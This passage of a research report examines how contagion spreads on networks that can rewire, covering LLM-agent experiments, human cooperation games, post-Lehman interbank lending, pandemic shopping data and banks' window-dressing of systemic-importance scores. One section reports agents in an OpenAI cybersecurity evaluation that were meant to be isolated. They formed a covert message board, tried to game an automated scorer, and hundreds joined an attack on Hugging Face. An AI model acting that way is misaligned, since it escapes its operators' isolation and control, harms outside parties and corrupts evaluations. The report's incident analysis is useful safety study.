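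But the share of exposed contacts that adopted the error was one third on all three networks, so the numbers are a third of two, four and five. If every task ran once on each network and each contact independently had a one-in-three chance of adopting the error, the probability of getting exactly one third on all three would be about 1 in 2,000. The tasks or the instructions probably determined how many agents would adopt the error. In that case the experiment confirms the model's arithmetic but doesn't show how agents respond to having more contacts.

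Niu and colleagues let the error continue to spread in 12 of the tasks. On average, it reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two contacts, and 33% when each had either four or five. Raising the number of contacts from four to five therefore increased how many agents adopted the error immediately, but not how many it eventually reached.

*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) studied whether agents pass on preferences when they judge one another's work. Three agents running on a DeepSeek model could choose among five reasoning strategies, such as working step by step or citing evidence. When a judge preferred an answer, the agent that wrote it became more likely to reuse that strategy. The preference faded quickly along a chain, where the product of three successive influences was about 1%.

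Liu reports that the same agents produce a cascade when each one judges all the others, but the evidence is weak. The index used to identify a cascade counts each agent's influence on itself as 1, so any positive influence between agents puts the index above the threshold of 1. Without those self-influences, the index would be about 0.39. In a direct test, the diversity of strategies fell by only about 1% of its maximum. Average influence was 0.20 with the real judges and 0.13 when coin flips replaced them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of the influence measured along the chain could also be noise, which weakens the evidence that influence fades there.

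### How far these results transfer

These experiments leave little doubt that the basic mechanism of static models also works among language-model agents. Posts, errors and conventions can spread from a few agents to most of a population or team. Watts's explanation of why some networks are vulnerable also applied to the agents in Baumann and Starnini's experiment. On the sparsest network, each new sharer of the gun post triggered an average of 0.79 other agents that needed only one contact to share it first, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts. The gun post was the only one whose cascades suddenly became large on that network.

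The same result shows why a ranking of networks for one post may not hold for another. The sparsest of the three networks was the hardest to tip for three of the posts but the easiest for the gun post. An operator who tested only the other posts could choose the sparsest network for safety and make the gun post more likely to spread.

The ranking of positions has better support, since committed agents were most dangerous at hubs with all four models that Passaro and colleagues tested. However, a hub always keeps its partners when links are fixed. In the naming game, an agent loses points each time it disagrees with a committed agent, so it would have a reason to drop that agent if it could. In the adaptive network of Yang and colleagues, this kind of avoidance kept often-infected nodes from being hubs.

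Only Baumann and Starnini's experiment provides evidence that the theory accurately predicts thresholds and cascade sizes, and it used one language model, one prompt and four posts. Its artificial networks also had few groups of mutual contacts, which are common in real social networks and make the theory less accurate.

Memory could cause larger errors. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of sharing a post each time it sees it, and it sees the post five times. If each decision is independent, the chance that it eventually shares is 83%. If it remembers its first decision and always repeats it, the chance stays at 30%. Testing each agent in fresh conversations would give 30% in both cases, so it could not distinguish a population in which most agents eventually share from one in which most do not.

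Baumann and Starnini suggest adding one feature at a time to the measurement, such as a persona or a history of past interactions, until the predicted and simulated cascades agree. This would show which features matter for a particular agent design, but it could take a very large number of queries. The number grows with the square of the largest degree, so even without memory, covering every degree up to 1,000 contacts would take about 100 million queries per post.

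## Experiments: agents that choose partners, learn or withdraw

In experiments with fixed links, participants can't react to a bad partner by leaving. Researchers have studied this reaction in people using games where players choose both how to behave and whom to play with.

### People who can change partners

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans*, varied how often players could change partners. The Harvard Gazette (2011) reported that nearly 800 volunteers took part. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, describe the rules and reanalyse the data. Groups averaged 20 people, and a fifth of all possible pairs were linked at the start, so each player had about four links. In each round, a player either cooperated, which took 50 points from the player for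 each neighbour and gave each neighbour 100, or defected, which changed no one's points.

In one condition, links stayed fixed. In two others, the program randomly picked 10% of pairs (the "viscous" condition) or 30% (the "fluid" condition) after each round and let one member of each pair make or break the link. In a group of 20, players averaged about one such decision per round in the viscous condition and about three in the fluid one.

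Cooperation declined over time in the fixed and viscous conditions but held steady in the fluid one. Players tended to drop defectors and link to cooperators, which Rand and colleagues say gave everyone a reason to cooperate.

Defection still spread from neighbour to neighbour in all three conditions. The regressions by Jordan and colleagues imply that, with fixed links, a cooperator's odds of switching to defection were about 10 times as high when all neighbours had defected as when all had cooperated. In the fluid condition, they were about 13 times as high. Freedom to rewire therefore didn't make players noticeably less sensitive to defecting neighbours. It probably helped by reducing the number of defectors they met and by giving defectors a reason to cooperate. If so, a response to failure measured on fixed links might still be useful when links change, provided the modeller also knows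 how they change.

Jordan and colleagues also conclude that cooperation was not contagious in the early fluid rounds, when players were still gaining many new partners. The evidence for this is weaker, because their estimate for those rounds was not statistically significant but was slightly larger than the significant estimate for fixed links. Better support comes from their finding that the influence of cooperating neighbours grew over time in the fluid condition, and grew significantly more than in the other two conditions.

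Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, gave players more control. Groups of 24 people played 12 rounds and chose whom to drop and whom to approach, with new links requiring both players' consent. One change every three rounds was enough to raise cooperation significantly, whereas about one decision per round had not been enough in the viscous condition of the earlier experiment. Choosing a particular partner probably does more to raise cooperation than deciding about a random one, although the games also differed in other ways.

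Wang and colleagues started some groups as four separate cliques of six and others as a random network, with five links per player in both. The starting network made no qualitative difference to cooperation. When players could change three or more links per round, nearly everyone was linked to everyone else by round four, so a map of the starting network would soon have been out of date.

Some of these groups later had what Wang and colleagues call a defection cascade, in which a few players defected late in the game and cooperators responded by defecting too instead of cutting the link. The payoffs help explain why. A cooperator lost only one point per round to each defecting partner. A player with 20 cooperating partners could gain at least 60 points in a round by switching to defection, and near the end there was little time for anyone to retaliate. When Wang and colleagues raised the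 loss from a defecting partner to five points and made mutual defection unprofitable, cooperators did cut links to defectors, and cooperation was higher and lasted longer. Avoidance, which epidemic models often assume, therefore depends on how much an agent loses by keeping a bad link.

### Language models that choose their contacts

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar game with eight language-model agents for 16 rounds. After each round, an agent could keep or drop a randomly chosen neighbour, or link to a randomly chosen stranger. The agents ran on four small, free models (Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-3), and the mixed groups shown here had two agents on each model.

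| Starting network | Links per agent at start | Links per agent at end | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world (mostly local links) | 6.25 | 6.5 | 66% |
| Hub-based | 3.5 | 5.75 | 70% |
| Random | 2.5 | 5 | 76% |

The starting network still affected the final one, but the differences in density narrowed. The gap between the densest and sparsest networks shrank from 3.75 links per agent to 1.5, and might have shrunk further in a longer game. Cooperation was higher in the random network, which Fardnia and colleagues attribute to its structure. That network also began with the fewest links, so density could be the cause. They don't report how much results varied between runs. The prompt affected cooperation more than the network did. Cooperation was 65% with a neutral prompt and 93% with a prompt to maximize the wealth of the whole society.

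Fardnia and colleagues did not plant a defector, but their Phi-3 agents came close to filling that role, cooperating only 28% to 37% of the time in the mixed groups. Mistral agents cooperated in every round when they played only with one another, and still did so at least 94% of the time in the mixed groups. Llama 3 agents in those groups cooperated at least 87% of the time. Defection seems to have spread to these two models less readily than it did among people, but without a fixed-link comparison we can't tell whether rewiring protected them or whether they cooperate whatever their partners do.

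In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) studied 50 agents without assigning them a task. The agents had different personas, kept their own memories and could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats. In each of ten runs from the same starting conditions, the agents first talked with many others and then narrowed their contacts to a few lasting pairs.

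Some pairs formed repeatedly. Pairs that lasted in at least four of the ten worlds were 1.9 times as common as expected by chance, even after allowing for some agents being more sociable than others, and those that lasted in at least five were 2.7 times as common. An operator who had watched several runs could therefore predict some of the links in the next. But the result held only for the original combination of language model and personas. Alisch and colleagues also did not impose or vary a starting network, so their experiment can't show whether the final network depends on the starting one. Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025), in *Learning to Make Friends*, likewise let ties form among agents that began with none.

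In a separate world, Alisch and colleagues added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to study how personas and memories shape an agent. They did not test, in any of their worlds, whether a failure or false belief would spread. Copying one agent's memories into another moved the recipient's scores on personality tests about 60% of the way towards the donor's. A response function measured on new agents may therefore become outdated as they accumulate memories, even if the model and prompt stay the same.

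In several of these experiments, networks that were free to change eventually settled. The fluid human networks settled by about round five, and few pairs of language-model agents that stopped talking started again. A static model could describe a settled network well until something fails, but it is an open question whether the failure would cause the links to start changing again.

### Investors that learn from losses

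Agents can also react by withdrawing. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to redeem their shares in a fund before its investments matured. Redemptions force the fund to sell assets early, so staying becomes less attractive as more investors leave. If the fund's economic fundamentals are weak enough, it fails whatever investors do, and if they are strong enough, it survives even if everyone redeems. When fundamentals are between these extremes, it makes sense for each investor to do what the others do.

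Some investors used Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning. In its simplest version, the algorithm keeps an estimate of what each action pays and updates it after each try:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate).

The agent usually picks the action with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other one. The learning rate α sets how much a single result changes the estimate.

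When the fund's investment could not default, these investors sensibly all redeemed if fundamentals were below a certain level and all stayed if they were above it. When the investment could default and leave those who stayed with nothing, they all redeemed even when fundamentals were strong. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the hot stove effect, named after a cat that burns itself once on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

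Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.2 with probability 95% and nothing otherwise, or 1.14 on average. An investor with an α of 0.2 has learned to value staying at 1.2. One default lowers that estimate to 0.96, so the investor starts to redeem. From then on, it observes the payoff from staying only when it experiments. If it experiments once in 100 rounds on average, it will stay for about 20 rounds until a default, then redeem for at least 100. It therefore redeems more than 80% of the time, although staying pays 14% more on average.

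In this example the investor never reacts to anyone else. The same may be largely true of the Q-learning investors when fundamentals were strong, since the fund could then have survived even if everyone else had withdrawn. Their joint exit looks more like a common exposure, through their shared learning rule, than a cascade. A possible remedy is to let investors who redeem record what staying would have paid. In the example, the estimate would then usually recover within a few rounds of a default.

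The same effect could keep an AI agent from returning to a good partner it dropped after one failure, because the agent gets no new evidence that the partner is reliable.

The language-model investors reasoned about the expected return from a description of the game instead of learning from repeated payoffs, so default risk hardly affected them, and they never redeemed when fundamentals were strong. When fundamentals were intermediate, the investors were hard to predict. Identical models with identical prompts formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some redeemed and others stayed. When Anand and colleagues gave each investor a slightly different, noisy private signal about the fundamentals, beliefs converged and the investors acted more alike, because the signals gave them a basis for choosing between two outcomes that had seemed equally plausible.

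### When withdrawals build on one another

Disagreement may do more harm when agents decide more than once. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with 15 language-model depositors over 12 rounds. The bank could survive if they stayed, but each withdrawal used up its cash or forced it to sell assets at a discount. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77% of runs. The depositors couldn't communicate or see one another's individual choices, so each withdrawal could influence the others' decisions only through the bank's published condition.

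This doesn't necessarily contradict the fund experiment, because Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which either outcome was possible. In a single round under such conditions, disagreement leads to partial redemption. Over several rounds, the first withdrawals can weaken the bank enough to change the minds of those who stayed.

The method may also have raised the failure rate. Each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, and the program used it to draw the action at random. A depositor that reported only 5% every round would have a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds, but would never withdraw if it always took its more likely action. Fu and colleagues ran each model only five times per condition. With four models, the bank failed in all five runs, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 55%.

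When depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, the failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. Commitments worked best when many agents made them early. They temporarily fixed links that agents could otherwise cut, and this made the bank safer, whereas fixed links had made cooperation decline among people. A likely reason for the difference is that dropping a defector mainly hurts the defector, while leaving a bank hurts the depositors who remain. But coalition members also shared information, so the lower failure rate can't be attributed to fixed links alone.

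### The missing experiment

None of these experiments introduces a failure among agents that are free to rewire and then repeats the test with fixed links. Each part of that design has been tried before. For instance, Suri and Watts (2011) placed artificial players that contributed everything or nothing among people on assigned networks (*Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*).

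| Experiment | Could players change links? | Fixed-link comparison | Planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues | Within limits | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suri and Watts | No | All links fixed | Yes |
| Fardnia and colleagues | Within limits | No | No |
| Alisch and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

A combined experiment with language-model agents could work as follows:

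1. Pay agents for correct answers to questions, and let them consult their partners. Make each link costly, so that the network doesn't fill up as it did in the human game.
2. Start some populations as cliques and others as random networks with the same number of links per agent. Let the agents choose partners until the network settles, then save every agent's complete state.
3. Make four copies of each population. In three of them, plant the same false answer in the same few agents.
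4. Freeze the links in the first copy and let agents keep rewiring in the second. In the third, change as many links per round as in the second, but choose them at random. Leave the fourth free to rewire with nothing planted.
5. Count how many agents adopt the false answer in each copy, and record every link change.

Comparing the first two copies shows whether rewiring changes the cascade. The third separates the effects of avoidance and ordinary turnover, which can be opposite, and the fourth shows how often agents reach the false answer on their own. Experimenters can't copy a group of people, but Alisch and colleagues have already saved and restarted a population of agents.

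To test a static model, the experimenter would measure the agents' response function in the frozen copy and use it to predict the cascade in the freely rewiring one. If the prediction works with the saved network, the static model applies to the rewiring population. If it works only with the links recorded in each round, the response function still applies, but the saved network is out of date. If both predictions fail, the agents probably respond differently when they are free to leave. The recorded links are available only after the cascade, so an operator could not use them to forecast it.

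Two variations would test the epidemic theory more directly. One would compare faults that partners can see with faults they can't. The other would plant the false answer in most of the agents instead of a few, because rewiring can create bistability, which small seeds alone would not reveal.

The experiment would need many populations, because agents in the same population influence one another and so aren't independent observations. If a large cascade occurred in half of the frozen populations and a quarter of the free ones, about 58 populations of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Comparing copies of the same population might reduce that number. The experimenter should also repeat the test with other models, because the recurring pairs that Alisch and colleagues found did not appear with every model.

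A further run could test bots as a defence. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, added simple bots that intervened in people's choice of partners, and cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% over the game. The bots used only local information, so an operator could try the same approach without mapping the whole network.

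## Observation: how real networks changed during crises and incidents

Records of payments, visits and messages can show whether links changed during a crisis and in which direction. They also help us judge whether a network map made beforehand would have predicted where the trouble spread. However, nobody can rerun a real crisis with its links held fixed, as an experimenter could with saved copies of AI agents.

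### Bank lending after Lehman

In the federal funds market, US banks lend one another money overnight without collateral. Most of these loans have no written contract and depend on an informal credit line, so a lender can cut a link by not lending the next day. Afonso, Kovner and Schoar, in *Stressed, Not Frozen*, examined how this market changed when Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday, 15 September 2008. They identified the loans in records from the Federal Reserve's payment system and followed 360 borrowing banks from April 2008 to February 2009.

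The market as a whole hardly changed. Banks still lent about $200 billion a day, and the number of borrowers stayed between 150 and 200, although the number of lenders fell somewhat. Regressions that compare each bank with its own earlier borrowing show much larger changes. The table gives these changes for the largest and smallest thirds of banks, with an asterisk marking those that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

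| Change from April–August 2008 | Large banks, 15 Sept | Large banks, 17 Sept–8 Oct | Small banks, 15 Sept | Small banks, 17 Sept–8 Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount borrowed | −25%* | −23%* | −6% | −8% |
| Number of lenders, for a given amount borrowed | −12%* | −6% | +4% | +7% |
| Interest rate relative to the official target (percentage points) | +0.15 | −0.32* | +0.94* | +0.15 |

These figures include only banks that borrowed on the day measured, so they omit any bank that found no lender. Large banks lost lenders but paid little more for what they could still borrow. Small banks kept most of their funding but at a much higher interest rate, and on the Tuesday they had about 16% more lenders than usual. Afonso and colleagues conclude that lenders in this market control their risk mainly by choosing how much to lend and to whom, and less by adjusting the interest rate.

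Lenders avoided the large banks with the most non-performing loans (loans that customers have stopped repaying). On the Monday, each extra percentage point of such loans was associated with about 39% less borrowing and 16% fewer lenders. Afonso and colleagues' regression implies that borrowing fell by about half for a bank one standard deviation worse than average. They report a fall of only 1%, apparently because they read a change of about 0.7 in a logarithm as 0.7%.

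The same regression shows an equally strong effect in the week before Lehman's bankruptcy. Lehman's failure therefore can't have started the avoidance, though it may have prolonged it. A map of the market from early summer would have been out of date before Lehman failed.

### What did not freeze

Lenders with many bad loans had the most reason to hoard cash, but they did not cut their lending more than others. Among large lenders, each extra percentage point of bad loans went with lending to about 8% more borrowers. Small lenders as a group lent about 18% less on the Monday, so there may have been some hoarding. Afonso and colleagues also cite a study by Acharya and Merrouche that found signs of hoarding among British banks in 2007 and early 2008.

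A US bank that can't borrow from other banks can turn to the Federal Reserve's discount window. Borrowing there costs more, and banks avoid it because it makes them look weak. On the Monday, 14 of the 360 banks used it, and only five of those also borrowed from other banks that day. The banks that used it had very low profits relative to their assets, so sound banks don't seem to have lost access to ordinary loans.

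Upper attributed much of the gridlock in 2008 to lenders who could not tell which borrowers were exposed to Lehman. That account may fit other markets better than the federal funds market, where lenders could apparently tell weak banks from sound ones. Afonso and colleagues cite an estimate by Gorton and Metrick for repo loans, which banks secure with bonds or other securities. In the two weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy, the average discount that lenders applied to collateral other than US Treasury securities rose from about 25% to 43%. Securities worth 100 then supported a loan of 57 instead of 75. A map of who lent to whom would not show this change.

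After the market closed on the Tuesday, the Federal Reserve announced an $85 billion loan to the insurer AIG. Afonso and colleagues argue that this rescue relieved fears about large banks. But rates for large banks had already returned to normal earlier that day, perhaps because lenders expected a rescue. The amounts these banks borrowed stayed well below their earlier level for the next three weeks, so anyone watching only interest rates would have concluded too early that the network had recovered.

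Afonso and colleagues found that balance sheets from December 2007 helped predict which large banks would lose lenders nine months later. They did not test whether a map of earlier loans predicted who would lose funding. Such a map would have been hard to draw, since only about 30% of the banks in the sample borrowed on a normal day. Data on each bank's condition may therefore be more useful than a list of its links for predicting this kind of spread.

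The direction of the change resembles avoidance in the epidemic models. But in those models, isolating a node only stops it from infecting others, while a bank that loses its lenders may fail as a result. Avoidance protected the lenders and put the weak banks in more danger.

### Visits to businesses in 2020

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans reduced their contacts far more than the law required. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used location data from about 45 million phones to count customer visits to more than 2.25 million businesses. Between the start of March and the week of 12 April, visits fell by about 60%.

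Many counties ordered people to stay at home during those weeks, and visits were about half as frequent where and when an order was in force. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the orders, because a local outbreak could both frighten customers and prompt an order. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared businesses in the same week and the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work, but on different sides of a county or state border. For example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under an order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa never had one. In these comparisons, an order reduced visits by only about 7%.

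The estimate was similar whether the neighbouring area never issued an order or issued one later. When governments repealed their orders, visits rose by about 5%. Customers did not travel further after an order took effect, which suggests that few crossed a border to shop. However, the method can't detect an effect that reaches both sides of a border. If the order in Illinois convinced people in Iowa that the virus was dangerous, they would have stayed at home too, and the comparison would understate the order's effect.

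Local deaths clearly reduced visits. If the relationship within commuting zones holds for the whole country, deaths account for about half of the total fall, and the rest must have had other causes, such as national news. In the epidemic models, caution that grows with local infection leaves the invasion threshold unchanged. But people who react to distant news can become cautious before the infection reaches them, which could raise the threshold where they live.

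People also changed where they went. Within each industry and state, visits fell by more than 70% at the busiest fifth of businesses but by only about 45% at the quietest fifth. Encounters between customers probably fell by more than visits did. If customers arrive independently and stay as long as before, the number of pairs who could meet in a shop is proportional to the square of its visits. A 70% fall in visits therefore removes 91% of those pairs, and a 45% fall removes 70%.

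A model that used January's visits would therefore have overestimated contact in shops. If visits fell by 60% everywhere, only 16% of the possible encounters would remain, so the overestimate would be about sixfold. The ranking of shops by risk changed less. A shop that had ten times as many visitors as its quiet competitor in January would still have had about five times as many in April. However, phone data do not show whether customers came close to one another, and Goolsbee and Syverson did not measure infections.

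Unlike the nodes in the model by Gross and colleagues, shoppers could not see who was infected, so they avoided people in general. They replaced few of the visits they gave up. The dense cluster of healthy nodes that causes sudden jumps in that model would probably not have formed in shops. Legal restrictions did redirect some visits. Goolsbee and Syverson estimate that limits on restaurants and bars reduced visits there by almost 30% and raised visits to other food sellers by 27%.

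The way people responded also changed over time. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, an update of the study again found that legal orders had modest effects in two further periods. In the summer, people responded mainly to recent deaths, while in the later period they responded more to the cumulative death toll. A response function measured in July might therefore have been wrong a few months later, even if the network had stayed the same.

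### AI agents that built their own network

Lenders and shoppers changed existing networks, but AI agents at OpenAI created a new one in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

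The main evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

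The main message board began late on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on an internal service that the agents shared. Other agents found the message and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Many more joined when OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. The board's growth therefore reflects both the launch schedule and the spread of a behaviour, and a transmission rate fitted to the total would mix the two.

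If at least 20,000 agents were running, no more than 6% of them took part, and those were not a random sample. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Stuck agents explored more widely, found the board and met other stuck agents. Links formed among the agents most likely to want the same shortcut, a pattern that a cascade model with randomly placed vulnerable nodes would not capture.

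### Who joined the attack

Many agents on the board were trying to work out how an automated scorer would judge their answers, and some hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. After one of them reported a breakthrough on 11 July, participation rose quickly from about 20% of the agents on the board, with newcomers joining faster than existing agents. METR estimates that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in, though some perhaps only briefly.

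This was probably due in part to common exposure, not only to contagion from one agent to another. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same unreleased model, most had similar problems, and all could read the same announcement. Hundreds might have reacted the same way even if none had cared what the others did. Agents also influenced each other to some extent. METR found that they tended to want to help their peers, and OpenAI lists the adoption of other agents' goals among the causes of the incident. Neither report can establish how many would have joined without seeing others do so.

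The most influential agents also changed within days. An agent with the same task as the board's founder, but a much larger budget, arrived about ten hours after the board began and soon became its main organiser. By METR's uncertain estimates, it sent about 20% of all work assignments on 9 July but about 5% on 11 July, when other agents were coordinating the attack. A defender who mapped the board on 9 July and stopped its main organiser would have missed the agents that led the attack two days later. The simulations by Passaro and colleagues did not include this kind of change, because their hubs kept their positions.

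Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply. METR doesn't know why the agents stopped. Because many ordinary participants stopped too, we can't tell from this episode whether removing the coordinators alone would have ended the attack.

### What a map could have shown

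The intended map had no links between agents, so on that map nothing could spread from one agent to another. A map with shared services as nodes, like the two-layer map of agents and suppliers, would have shown a possible path, because every agent could reach the same internal service. It would not have shown how many agents would use that path or what for.

Agents formed a new network after their messages were deleted. They had been leaving notes for one another since May. In early July, after an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service for security reasons, which erased the notes as a side effect. New evaluation runs began on the evening of 7 July. By the following afternoon, some agents had started a message board, and a few hours later another agent, unaware of that board, started the main one. Two separate starts in about a day suggest that lasting conditions produced the links, probably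 including the shared service and the large number of impossible tasks. OpenAI also believes that the agents' habit of communicating came from training in which some of them worked together.

METR's numbers are less certain than they look. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and says these agents made errors and showed poor judgment. Most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the main board, so METR could not compare those agents with similar ones that never found it. That comparison would show more clearly which agents are likely to form such links.

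### Moltbook and the question of who is acting

Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, has a much larger population. Passaro and colleagues cite research that describes hundreds of thousands of agents in communities where interaction is highly hierarchical. If a few accounts are hubs, a false belief might spread most easily from them. But a description of the usual pattern doesn't show how links would change after a failure.

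It is also unclear how much of the pattern on Moltbook comes from the agents. An account's owner could tell the agent what to post or whom to answer, or write the post directly, and the record of replies might look the same as if the agent had acted alone. In that case, a hierarchy among the accounts would partly reflect people's choices. Researchers would need to know how often owners intervene before they could use the platform to estimate how autonomous agents choose partners.

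### From single cases to rates

Researchers study crises and incidents because something went wrong, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often links change in ordinary operation. The cases, including the Flash Crash and the run on Silicon Valley Bank, also lack a comparison in which the links stayed fixed. The study of business visits comes closest to having a control group, but its border comparison isolates the effect of legal orders, not the effect of avoidance on the epidemic.

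Each record also covers only some kinds of link. The federal funds data leave out repo loans, and the phone data leave out visits to friends. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the shared service, but METR found that some agents also exchanged files elsewhere.

The Hugging Face incident shows that a designed map can be wrong, but not how often. A count of reported incidents would probably be too low. The first message OpenAI has identified dates from 12 May. One of its teams noticed such activity later that month, but the leaders who handled the security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI uncovered the full extent only after an alert on 19 July. Another company that reports no unplanned links may not have looked for them.

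An operator could search the logs of randomly chosen past evaluations to estimate how often agents that should have been isolated communicated with each other. If a thorough search of 300 evaluations found no such communication, the operator could be 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than about 1% of similar evaluations. The operator should count evaluations, not agents, because agents that share a service can all find the same message board.

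## Observation: how banks respond to being scored for systemic importance

People may act differently if they know in advance that they will be measured, though searching old logs can't change what agents already did. Static cascade models leave out this reaction to being measured. The best evidence on it comes from large banks, because regulators score them every year on how much harm their failure would do, and a higher score costs them money.

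### Why measuring a risk can change it

Economists have discussed this problem since the 1970s. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law. The Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976, is that forecasts of a new policy's effects rely on past behaviour, but people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Danielsson applied Goodhart's law to finance in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2002), arguing that a risk model breaks down when regulators make banks use it. The model's data come from a time when traders weren't all acting on it. When they all do, shared risk limits can amplify selling.

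Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a mathematical form. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Write θ for the settings of a predictive model and D(θ) for the data that result once people have responded to its predictions. The settings θ* are performatively stable if

θ* minimizes the average prediction error on D(θ*).

In other words, retraining the model on the data it helped to produce would leave it unchanged.

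Suppose a regulator publishes a bank's expected loss, and the bank cuts its risk in response, so that

actual loss = 12 − 0.5 × predicted loss.

1. The regulator predicts 12, the loss without any prediction. The bank reacts, and the loss is 6.
2. The regulator updates the prediction to 6. The bank relaxes, and the loss is 9.

Further updates approach 8, where the prediction and the loss are equal. If the bank reacts three times as strongly, with 1.5 in place of 0.5, the two are equal at 4.8, but repeated updates move away from that value. A prediction of 5 leads to 4.5, then 5.25, then about 4.1. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions and the error measure meets certain conditions.

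A stable prediction doesn't rule out a problem, because the recorded number would also settle at 8 if the bank had moved its losses to where the regulator doesn't count them.

### How regulators score banks

Regulators call the highest-scoring banks global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) describe the scoring rules in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*. Each bank reports 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial institutions, complexity, cross-border activity, and how hard its services would be to replace. Its score on each indicator is its share of the total for a sample of about 75 of the largest banks. The overall score is a weighted average of these shares in hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 2% of the total on every indicator scores 200. At 130, a bank must hold extra capital equal to 1%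 of its risk-weighted assets. This surcharge rises by half a percentage point at 230, 330 and 430, and by a full point at 530. Most of the data are from a single day, the last of the bank's financial year. The score measures how much a bank owes other institutions and how much they owe it, but not which institutions they are, so it isn't a network model.

A bank near a threshold can greatly reduce the capital it needs by shrinking briefly. Suppose a bank with risk-weighted assets of €500 billion would otherwise score 234. It holds 5% of the sample's over-the-counter derivatives, which are contracts that firms trade privately instead of on an exchange. The face value of these contracts has a weight of 6.67% in the score, so they contribute 33 points. If the bank cuts them by a fifth just before the year ends, its score falls to about 228 and it needs €2.5 billion less capital.

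### The evidence for window-dressing

Researchers call such a temporary cut window-dressing. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020) looked for it among US G-SIBs in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* In data the Federal Reserve published with their note, over-the-counter derivatives fell by a statistically significant 13.4% in the fourth quarter, while total exposures fell by 0.8%, which was not significant. In a longer paper, *How Do Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Capital Surcharges?* (2021), they found that the drop in derivatives was larger at G-SIBs than at other banks and grew after the surcharges began. Most of the drop came from interest rate swaps, in which two parties exchange one stream of interest payments for another.

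Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019) found in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at year-end. The reductions were larger among banks with greater incentives to make them and among banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust.

To estimate how much this changed the results, Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2023) recalculated EU banks' scores using data from the quarter-ends before and after each year-end. They found that G-SIBs' official scores were materially lower on average than the recalculated ones. According to Naylor and colleagues, the study estimated that up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements as a result between 2014 and 2020, and that three of these avoided G-SIB status.

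These studies do not establish whether the score caused the cuts. Trading slows over the holidays anyway, and bank levies, stress tests and annual accounts often use the same date. G-SIBs also differ from smaller banks in their business models.

Naylor and colleagues studied this using quarterly data on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the changes in two groups. Suppose banks near a threshold used to cut derivatives by 4% at year-end and now cut them by 14%, while other banks went from 4% to 8%. The first group's cut grew by 10 percentage points and the second's by 4, so the estimated effect of the score is the difference, 6 points. This assumes that without the score, both groups' cuts would have changed by the same amount.

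The two groups behaved in broadly similar ways before the surcharge began to take effect in 2016. Afterwards, banks near a threshold cut their derivatives significantly more than the others. Naylor and colleagues estimate that the score caused year-end reductions of about €30 trillion in face value, which is about 5% of the global total and half of the year-end fall. They found a similar pattern in repo loans, but the evidence was weaker.

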